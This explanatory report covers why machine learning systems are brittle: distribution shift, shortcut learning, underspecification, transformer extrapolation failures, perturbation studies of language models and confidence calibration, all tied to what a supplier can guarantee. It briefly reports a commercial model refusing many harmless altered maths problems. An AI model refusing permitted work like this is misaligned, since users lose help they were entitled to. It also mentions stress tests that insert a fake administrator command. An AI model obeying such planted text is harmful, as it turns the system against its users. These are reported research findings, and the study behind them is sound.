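# Brittleness of machine learning systems and what can be guaranteed to customers

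## What is a brittle system, and what could a guarantee promise?

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance how the program responds to each kind of input. The developer of a learned system picks a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs an algorithm that changes the weights to reduce the function's mistakes on the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this process for the large models behind today's chatbots. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and pedestrian detectors in automated cars are built the same way. Such a system is brittle if a change that should matter little, such as a rephrased sentence or a patch of fog, makes it perform much worse. Brittleness makes it hard for a supplier to tell a customer what the product will do, and "guarantee"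 can mean several quite different commitments.

### Fitting a model to examples

Each training example pairs an input x with its correct output y. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad the model's output f(x) is when the right answer is y. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out, training largely consists of making the average loss over the n examples small:

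(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The developer wants a low risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of cases, but almost never has the whole population, and so uses the average over the examples instead. This works to the extent that the examples resemble the population. The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the examples came. Many of these systems, including language models, are also probabilistic models, which assign probabilities to possible outputs. The product then picks or samples one.

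To test a fitted model, the developer runs it on examples held back from training and counts the errors. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always select these examples at random from the same collection as the training data. The score is therefore evidence about further cases from that collection, and about other cases only if there is reason to think they are similar.

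A classifier can score highly on a test set and still be useless in practice. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. It would have scored just as well on a test set drawn from the same samples, but it would have been useless to a doctor trying to tell whether an older man had the disease.

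Suppose a retailer has a refund assistant that reads each customer's request and order record, then approves or refuses the refund. It handles 10,000 requests a month, and it was right on 95% of a test set of past requests. If next month's requests resemble the past ones, the retailer should expect about 500 wrong decisions.

The 95% figure doesn't show which 500 requests the system gets wrong. If they all concern gifts that somebody else paid for, the retailer can send gift requests to its staff, but it has no such remedy if the errors are scattered at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Average accuracy also doesn't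 show what the errors cost. In one of the paper's two test suites, which simulates customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

### When the cases change

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in use. It can occur without any new kinds of cases. Suppose that 90% of past requests were routine returns, on which the assistant was right 98% of the time, and 10% concerned goods damaged in transit, on which it was right 68% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 95%. The retailer then changes its courier, and damage claims rise to 30% of requests. Overall accuracy drops to 89% and monthly errors rise from 500 to 1,100, although the model is as accurate as before on each kind of request.

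Statisticians classify shifts by which probabilities change. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The courier case is one example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another, a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night.

In label shift, some correct answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. A faulty batch of kettles would cause label shift for the refund assistant, because more claims would deserve approval but they would read like earlier claims that deserved it.

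Concept shift changes the right answer while the inputs stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, which count as "local" or "world" depending on where the newspaper has its office. The retailer causes a concept shift whenever it rewrites its policy. If it cuts the return window from 30 days to 14, the correct answer to a request on day 20 changes from yes to no, even though the request is worded the same way.

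Different kinds of shift need different remedies. For covariate shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes a correction that weights each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. Damage claims are now three times as common, so each one in the training data would count three times. The method works only if every case that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in training. If that chance was zero, the weight would have to be infinite. Reweighting old requests cannot supply examples of a product line that the shop did not yet sell. A request about that product line is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. After an abrupt concept shift, the best remedy is often to collect new answers and train again.

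The same chapter includes a short argument that no method copes with every shift. If the stream of cat and dog pictures stayed exactly the same, but from tomorrow the correct label for every cat was "dog" and for every dog "cat", no algorithm given only the pictures could detect the change, let alone correct for it. The shorter return window is a milder version of this problem. Any promise about how often a learned system will be right has to assume something about how future cases relate to past ones.

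Sometimes the product itself disrupts that relation. The Georgetown research centre CSET describes Google's attempt to predict influenza outbreaks from search queries. The model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google quietly ended it in 2015. Google released few details, but CSET thinks people's search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product. A refund assistant could have a similar problem, since customers will learn which wording gets a claim approved.

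### Brittleness

Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change in the input or setting that should matter little. Deciding which changes should matter little takes judgement. Failing on a photograph too dark for anyone to read is not a sign of brittleness, because the photograph has lost information. Failing on a stop sign at a slight angle is, because almost nothing has been lost. Rabanser and colleagues give examples closer to the refund assistant: an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or one that fails when a database returns its columns in a different order. A model may also handle an out-of-distribution input well but fail on a familiar one after a trivial edit, so brittleness is not the same as failing out of distribution.

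Odd inputs can arise by accident or by design. *Safety*, a chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook Machine Learning in Production, illustrates both with traffic signs. Fog, poor light or an ageing camera can make a model miss a stop sign, and researchers have also made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit by placing a few small stickers on it. Lohn treats such adversarial examples as a subset of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and keeps them somewhat apart from certification. He remarks that nobody calls cars brittle because anyone can drain their brake fluid. Attackers also differ from natural conditions such as snow in that they can adapt to defeat a classifier.

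This separation works less well for a product that pays out money. A rare natural input occurs with some frequency, so an error rate can account for it. If one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that causes the refund assistant to make an error, the retailer will see it about once in ten months. But if somebody posts the phrase on a forum, it may arrive hundreds of times in a week, and the error rate measured on past requests will no longer apply.

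Lohn also disputed the usual account of brittleness, in which a system works well within certain bounds and breaks easily outside them. He argued that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, are not certain to do either.

Lohn argued against the first half by comparing error rates with industrial safety standards. The best classifiers at the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, got the label right a little under 90% of the time, and had the right one among their top five guesses well over 90% of the time. That is more than one failure in a hundred uses, even on familiar kinds of images. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets four levels for equipment in occasional use, from roughly one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000, and the classifiers reached only the lowest. The gap is much wider for continuous use. At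 ten images a second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay within one failure per thousand hours, the loosest numerical level in aviation. This calculation is harsh because it counts every misread image as a failure of the whole system. Lohn notes that engineers can build a system more reliable than its parts, but his point about the order of magnitude still holds.

He challenged the second half with an experiment. He took a thousand random ImageNet pictures, degraded them in ten ways (such as blur, noise, darkening and patches that hide part of the image) at ten strengths each, and tested five existing networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, but in some cases it dropped suddenly. Under one kind of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Many small patches did more damage than one large patch that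 hid about the same area. The networks also had different weaknesses. Two coped comparatively well with changes in brightness, and two others with noise. Published figures for a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, gave similar evidence. It got about 5% of words wrong on clean read speech and 22% on recordings with real background noise, while the error rate of human transcribers rose from about 6% to 12%.

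A curve of this kind is smooth because it averages over a thousand pictures that flip from a right label to a wrong one at different strengths of blur. Each picture still flips abruptly, so a customer whose request is close to such a flip faces brittleness in the old sense. Lohn did, however, cast doubt on the idea of a safe region of inputs with a visible boundary, inside which a supplier could promise correct behaviour.

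Later evidence from agents also gives that idea little support. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably a system performs, had improved much less than accuracy. Most models lost little performance when tools failed or data was reformatted, but many still did worse when the instruction was reworded. The customer-service evidence comes from only 26 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

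### Four promises under one word

A supplier who guarantees the refund assistant could be promising that the same request always gets the same answer, that errors stay below a stated rate, that some property holds for every request in a stated set, or that the supplier will pay when the assistant fails. Any one of these promises can hold without the other three.

Repeatability is the easiest property to mistake for quality. An assistant that pays every claimant twice the purchase price is perfectly repeatable and wrong on every request. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successful runs p, and computing (2p − 1)². A task that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as a task that always succeeds, while a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Repeatability also covers only identical requests, and even an added comma makes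 a request different. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted language models usually lack even this property because server load affects the arithmetic, though engineers can restore it.

A bound on the failure rate comes closer to what most buyers want. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the refund assistant, somebody has to decide whether a correct approval with the wrong amount counts as a failure, and whether the claim covers requests in Spanish. The evidence no longer applies when the conditions change materially, so the new courier or the shorter return window could invalidate it. Even a valid bound doesn't guarantee consistent answers or limit the size of an error.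 An assistant that errs at random on two requests in a hundred satisfies a 5% limit, but it may give the same customer a different answer on another day, and one of its errors may be a £10,000 refund for a kettle.

A proof, by contrast, covers every input in the stated set, including those an attacker would choose, but it often establishes very little about each. Machine Learning in Production gives the usual formal definition of robustness: for all inputs x and x′, if the distance between them is less than ε, then f(x) = f(x′). Someone has to choose the distance, which is why the chapter stresses the question "Robust against what?". A model that gives different answers within a continuous range of inputs can't satisfy the condition everywhere, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between answers. The condition also doesn't require the outputs to be correct, so a program that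 refuses every refund satisfies it.

The proof may also concern the ordinary code around the model. For example, a few lines of code can block any refund above the purchase price, whatever the model produces. This cap would still be certain to hold if the model were replaced by a coin toss between refusal and full payment, but the answers would vary from one attempt to the next and half of them would be wrong.

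A supplier can promise compensation however the model behaves. Lohn lists penalties for faulty products, testing before release and monitoring in use as ways industries obtain assurance, and mentions the liability and recalls that carmakers face. A supplier could sell the retailer an assistant that chooses at random between refusing a claim and paying it double, promise to cover every loss, and keep that promise for as long as its money lasted. Another supplier could deliver fixed answers, a well-measured error rate and a proven cap, yet owe nothing under its contract for the 500 errors. Compensation moves the cost of an error from the retailer to the supplier, but the customer whom the assistant wrongly refused still has to notice the mistake and complain.

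## Why do learned systems fail on inputs unlike their training data?

Training picks a rule that fits the examples, but other rules may fit them equally well and give different answers on a new kind of input. The rule may depend on something that happened to accompany the right answer in the examples, such as the background of a photograph. It may also be accurate over the range of values in the examples and wrong beyond it. Experimenters have demonstrated each of these failures in models whose training data they knew. Evidence of these failures in current language models is more mixed, partly because nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what the training data contained.

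### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. An invented example shows why training produces them. A developer has 1,000 photographs for training a classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background matches the animal in 950 photographs. A model that uses only the background is right on 95% of them, and on about 95% of a test set from the same collection. If 95% of the cows stood on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same model would be right on only 5%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

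Suppose the model could also use the animal's shape, which gives the right answer only 90% of the time because some animals are distant or half hidden. Shape would work equally well against any background. But a model that used shape alone would make 100 mistakes on the 1,000 photographs, while the background model makes 50, so training favours the background.

Combining the two cues doesn't help. If they err independently, only the background is right in 9.5% of photographs (0.95 × 0.10) and only the shape in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). When the cues disagree, the background is right about twice as often as the shape, so the most accurate rule always follows the background, and its accuracy also drops to 5% after the reversal. More photographs from the same collection would not change these percentages, but clearer ones could. If the shape were right 98% of the time, only the background would be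 right in 1.9% of photographs and only the shape in 4.9%, so the most accurate rule would follow the shape.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a 2019 study of a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous. Their judgement may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, in which case a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible test score. But the classifier is meant to help with the diagnosis, before anyone has marked the lesion.

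The refund assistant could learn a similar fault. Suppose the retailer's staff used to add a return label to the order record after deciding to approve a claim. The label would predict approval almost perfectly in past records, so an assistant that relied on it would score well on a test set of past requests. But new requests reach the assistant before anyone has added a label, so it would refuse customers whom the staff would have refunded.

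### Equal scores, different models

In the ink case, the wrong model scores higher on the test, but often the right and wrong models score the same. If the background matched the animal in only 90% of the photographs, a background model and a shape model would both score 90%, and the developer would have no reason in the data to prefer either. On photographs where that pattern was reversed, the shape model would still score 90% and the background model would score 10%.

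D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. A good model may be among them, but nothing in the procedure selects it. They also describe how to tell this problem from a fault in the data. If the data lead every model to the same bad rule, two identically trained models should share the same defects. If the data fit several rules, models that differ only in some arbitrary choice should behave differently on new kinds of input.

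The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test set, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. In a stress test on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, most of the copies scored between about 15% and 24%. Ordinary test scores gave little help in picking out the better copies, because their correlation with scores on each of the stress tests was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

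However, most of the drop was common to all 50 copies. Their average fell by 56 points, and the seeds account only for a spread of a few points around that lower average. Underspecification explains why apparently equal models diverge, but not why all of them did badly on pixelated pictures.

The copies also differ more than their average scores suggest. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, their accuracies varied by only about 0.2 percentage points around 26%, but two copies gave different answers on 51% of the photographs. On ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 25%. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, but a customer who swapped one copy for another would still have seen about half the outputs change.

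The same pattern appeared in 30 larger models that had trained on 300 million images before their final training on ImageNet. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On very low-contrast images, it averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample of those images could not easily explain the difference. Two of the models had almost the same calibration (how closely stated confidence matches actual success) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar test on skin photographs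 gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for some skin types varied between models, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one type, and the researchers called that analysis exploratory.

These experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, and the largest language model was a version of BERT with 340 million weights. Repeating the full experiments on a current language model would mean training it dozens of times, which hardly anyone can afford. The final stage of training is much cheaper to repeat, and the effect appeared there too. A supplier who adapted the refund assistant twice using the same data could get two models that are both right on 95% of past requests but treat an unfamiliar kind of claim differently.

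D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their procedure enforces. They recommend writing the missing requirements as stress tests. This works for conditions somebody has thought of, such as a new camera, and they expect the tests to need revision as requirements and the world change.

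### Outside the training range

The cow and camel classifiers went wrong because the examples supported a bad rule. A model may also fail when the examples leave no doubt about the right rule. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) tests transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in this situation. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. Each input was a list of points on a curve followed by a new x, and the model had to predict the corresponding y.

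The simplest curves were straight lines, y = a + bx. Two points determine a line, and the model saw up to 40 noiseless points before its last prediction. During training, the researchers drew a, b and x at random between −1 and 1. In the test, they widened the range of a and b but not x. They also trained models on wider ranges of all three. The mean squared errors were as follows.

| Training range | Tested on −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
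|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,374 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

The larger size of the answers explains very little of the increase in squared error. Answers ten times as large would multiply the squared error by 100, from 0.000009 to 0.0009, but the narrow model's error rose to 27.06. Its error rose from 0.002% to 65% of the average squared size of the correct answers, where a model that always answered zero would score 100%. Least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line, stayed exact throughout. Curves up to the sixth degree gave similar results.

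Widening the training range reduced errors across the wider range but didn't remove the failure beyond it. The model trained on −5 to 5 had an error of 0.03 over that whole range, compared with 4.29 for the narrow model. On the narrow model's own training range, however, the wider model's error was over a thousand times larger. At twice its training range, the wider model's error was roughly 4% of the average squared answer, compared with 2% for the narrow model at twice its own. The model trained on −100 to 100 was useless even well inside its range. The researchers don't treat this as evidence against the architecture, since such large and variable targets make training itself harder. Longer training didn't improve accuracy, and rescaling each set of examples to a standard size didn't remove the failure either.

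The researchers identified two features of the architecture that contribute to the failure. One is that a standard transformer rescales its internal numbers to a fixed overall size just before the output, which limits how large any prediction can be. The predictions therefore flatten out while the correct answers, which follow a straight line, keep growing. But a model trained without this step had an error of 36 at ten times the training range, slightly worse than before, so the limit was not the only thing preventing a correct calculation.

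The other feature is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. Each position gets a score z, and its weight is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all positions. The exponential makes the weights sensitive to gaps between scores. If one position's score is 2 above each of 40 others, its weight is about 16%, but with a lead of 8 it is about 99%. As the new x moved away from the training range, the gaps grew, until the first layer was in effect using about two of the dozens of positions. Flattening the weights didn't fix the failure, even when the model trained with flatter weights from the start, so concentrated attention can be only part of the explanation.

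A single unusual value in the input can also cause a model to mispredict ordinary values. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, gave a small transformer points on the line y = x, beginning with x = 100 and x = −1.09. Those two points determine the line, but the model predicted 2.15 for x = 0.78 and 0.96 for x = 0.26. In another task, the model had to judge whether every number in a list was positive. When the list contained the number 70, nearly all the attention went to it and the model answered yes regardless of the other numbers, although it could classify numbers correctly one at a time. Replacing the exponential in the attention calculation with a slower-growing function that the model could adjust in training improved the results on both tasks.

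The same researchers tested two of Meta's 2024 language models on the list task. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, handled unusual numbers better but failed on longer lists. The smaller Llama 3.1, after extra training on the task, handled large numbers but still failed on lists longer than those in the extra training.

### Altered reasoning problems

It is easy to find inputs unlike the training data of a model trained only on lines with coefficients between −1 and 1. It is less obvious which inputs would cause similar failures in a language model, because it has trained on a huge and varied body of text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tried to connect the two cases. In models with controlled training data, step-by-step reasoning degraded sharply when the task, the length or the format changed, and the paper reports the same pattern in leading language models of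 the time. This similarity suggests a common cause, but similar drops in performance can have different causes.

Other researchers alter problems that models already solve and measure how much accuracy falls. They usually take the problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and making 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they suggested that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

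Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of those models and found much weaker evidence. A model that can't handle a problem's template may fail on all fifty versions of it, so the versions are not independent tests. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. They also found that the new versions contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight models, the change lost its significance under all four alternative prompt formats they tried.

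This makes lower scores weaker evidence that the models don't reason, but trouble with larger numbers is itself a failure on less familiar inputs. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of studies from 2021 to 2025, describes arithmetic procedures that don't extend to numbers longer than those in training. All of this evidence concerns older systems. Długosz and colleagues retested only downloadable models, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and left out the four OpenAI models in the original study.

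Extra text reduced accuracy more than new names and numbers did. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that adding a few distracting sentences without numbers to GSM8K and harder competition problems had little effect, but adding sentences with numbers reduced accuracy by as much as 51.55%. The models also solved 20–40% of the problems with the question deleted, which the paper treats as a sign of memorisation. But a person could often guess the missing question too, because a story about a shopper's purchases usually ends by asking for the total, so this result is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem.

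At least one later model withstood such distractions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 GSM-Symbolic problems into 4,473 variants, with up to five levels of severity, and tested four models from 2024 and 2025. Golsefid counted a model as collapsed at the lowest severity level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, collapsed when problems included irrelevant or padded context, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, handled such context well. The stronger models also handled typing errors, layout changes and rewording, although rewording causes other problems in products.

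All four models' performance collapsed when the problem included a contradictory instruction. These instructions ranged from a mild hint at the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at noticing that essential information was missing. A refund assistant with the same weakness might calculate the refund for a kettle even though the claim says the customer returned it the day before buying it.

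Some commercial models from early 2026 also withstand drastic changes of format. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) applied 13 such changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, including reversing the words, interleaving two problems, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each prompt included instructions for undoing the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient, while the average accuracy of the downloadable models fell by as much as 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the commercial models because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. Those refusals are failures for the user, but they are not evidence of bad reasoning.

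These alterations are harsher than anything a customer is likely to type, and they require the model to decode the problem as well as solve it. The researchers also counted answers that exceeded the length limit as wrong. To separate reasoning from decoding, they gave the models several unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last. The downloadable models still became less accurate as their earlier working filled the input, while the commercial models lost less accuracy.

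*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar contrast for mistakes in the input. When a partly worked solution contained an arithmetic error, three small models lost between 35% and 58% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 lost 7% and Qwen3 235B lost 3%. GPT-4o mini, the older model in the test, tended to carry the wrong figure through to the end.

Ordinary typing errors can still reduce the accuracy of newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard slips reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical tasks. Swapping letters reduced accuracy less. When the model reasoned at length before answering, keyboard slips lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop among the leading systems in the study. The exact sizes are uncertain because each task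 had only 100 questions, which makes an 11-point drop about twice its standard error. These results contrast with Golsefid's finding that stronger models tolerate noisy text, but the studies used different questions and corrupted them in different ways.

A language model's resistance to one alteration of a problem is poor evidence that it will resist another. Together, the results support neither the general claim that language models fail whenever a problem looks different nor a supplier's claim that the weakness has gone.

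### What is outside the training data of a large model?

This kind of test compares a model's performance on two versions of a problem, so it can measure brittleness without knowledge of the training data. Explaining a drop in performance is harder, because a researcher has to know the training distribution to say that the altered version was outside it. For the line-fitting models, the researcher could simply read off the range of the training data. Makers of commercial language models often disclose little about their data, which may well include public problems like those in GSM8K. It may also include altered versions that researchers have published, so a smaller drop in a newer model could mean better reasoning or earlier exposure to those versions.

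Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that the usual definition is also too simple. A large model trains in stages on different data, first on a vast body of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on people's preferences between answers. They define an input as out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold. They count it as out of distribution for the model if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters to the task. A coding request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of text from the first stage but nothing in the instruction examples. If the model fails on it, the model may have the relevant knowledge but not have learned to apply it to such requests, in which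 case training it on more facts would not fix the problem.

The definition clarifies the question, but outsiders still can't answer it. Somebody has to choose the threshold and decide which stages matter, and for many models nobody outside the laboratory has a representative sample of the training data. Without one, they can't refute a critic who attributes every success to familiar inputs or a supporter who attributes every failure to an unfair test.

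Some inputs clearly fall outside what training covers. Wang and colleagues point to private documents and facts more recent than the training data. Adjusting the model's weights cannot supply this information unless somebody provides it. They also include exact calculations, such as multiplying very long numbers, but support this with experiments and a sketch of an argument, not a full proof. They propose having the system look things up, use a calculator or pass the case to a person, which requires it to first detect that it needs help.

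The retailer can compare new requests with its own past ones without knowing the whole training distribution. It also knows when it has launched a product or changed its returns policy, and the assistant can apply a new policy reliably only if somebody gives it the text.

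## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it receives something it can't process, but a learned system rarely does. Its weights define a calculation that turns any input of the right format into an output, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. For example, a classifier for cows and camels assigns the two animals probabilities that add up to 100%, even when the photograph shows a bicycle, and it may well give 99% to one of them. The retailer with the refund assistant would see nothing unusual, because an approval for a product line launched last week looks just like an approval for a kettle.

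To warn that an answer may be wrong, the model or another program has to compute a separate score. This can be a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the answer is right, or a novelty score, which estimates how much the input differs from the training data. An input can score high on both, because a model can answer some unfamiliar inputs correctly.

### Calibration and discrimination

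A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with a weather forecaster. A lenient test requires only that the average forecast equal the fraction of days on which it rained. A stricter test requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

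calibration error = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total number of answers.

Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. If c is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and w that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

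discrimination = P(c > w) + ½ × P(c = w)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Statisticians call this quantity the AUC.

Suppose the refund assistant reports 95% confidence on every request and is right on 95% of them. Its calibration error is zero, but its discrimination is 0.5 because right and wrong decisions all get the same score. Staff therefore can't use the score to find any of the 500 monthly errors. If they had time to review 2,000 requests, they would have to pick them at random and would find about 100 errors.

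Another assistant also makes 500 errors, but it reports 99% confidence on 8,000 requests and 79% on the other 2,000. Both figures are accurate, so its calibration error is also zero, but its discrimination is 0.84. Staff who reviewed the 2,000 lower-confidence requests would see 420 of the 500 errors.

A model can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. An assistant that reported 60% on every right decision and 59% on every wrong one would rank them perfectly, but its calibration error would be about 41 percentage points if each figure had its own bin. The developer could correct the figures by checking how often past decisions with each one were right. This correction can't identify the errors of the assistant that always reports 95%, because its right and wrong decisions have the same figure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure the two properties separately in agents.

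Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In the courier example, when damage claims rise to 30% of requests, accuracy drops to 89%, so a constant confidence of 95% becomes six points too high. Even before the change, it was three points too low for routine returns and 27 points too high for damage claims.

### Where confidence scores come from

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to its own output. This works most directly when the output is a choice from a short list, such as "approve" or "refuse". The probability of a written answer is harder to interpret, because the model divides probability among many ways of phrasing the same thing.

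Later training can also make these probabilities less reliable. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards some responses over others) and less well calibrated afterwards, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar pattern in four small open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences than before.

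A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but these percentages tend to be too high. Or the developer can ask whether a given answer is correct, or ask before the model answers whether it knows the answer, and use the probability the model assigns to "yes". Moon tests all of these methods and points out that the yes-or-no scores are not probabilities of being correct until someone recalibrates them on questions with known answers. Such scores can also help to build sets of candidate answers with guaranteed coverage, though that guarantee has its own conditions.

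The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, and the disagreement shows that it was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so two attempts could easily have agreed and both been wrong. Repetition helps detect errors that vary between attempts, but it would not expose a refund assistant that relied on the return label, because it would make the same mistake every time.

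### Why training can reward a confident guess

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, as confidently as facts. Kalai and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations arise in pretraining, when a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text, and persist because of how developers score models afterwards. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

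Their argument generously assumes that the training text contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The researchers imagine testing this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half of it random false ones. They prove that

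share of false statements in the model's output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it. This δ is a weak form of calibration error, and pretraining tends to make it small.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both mean that the model writes false statements. If it accepts a tenth of the false statements, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model must also put about a tenth of its output below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and false statements make up the rest of that tenth. The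 factor of 2 arises because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

The bound matters most for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. No classifier can work out a birthday it has never seen, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times.

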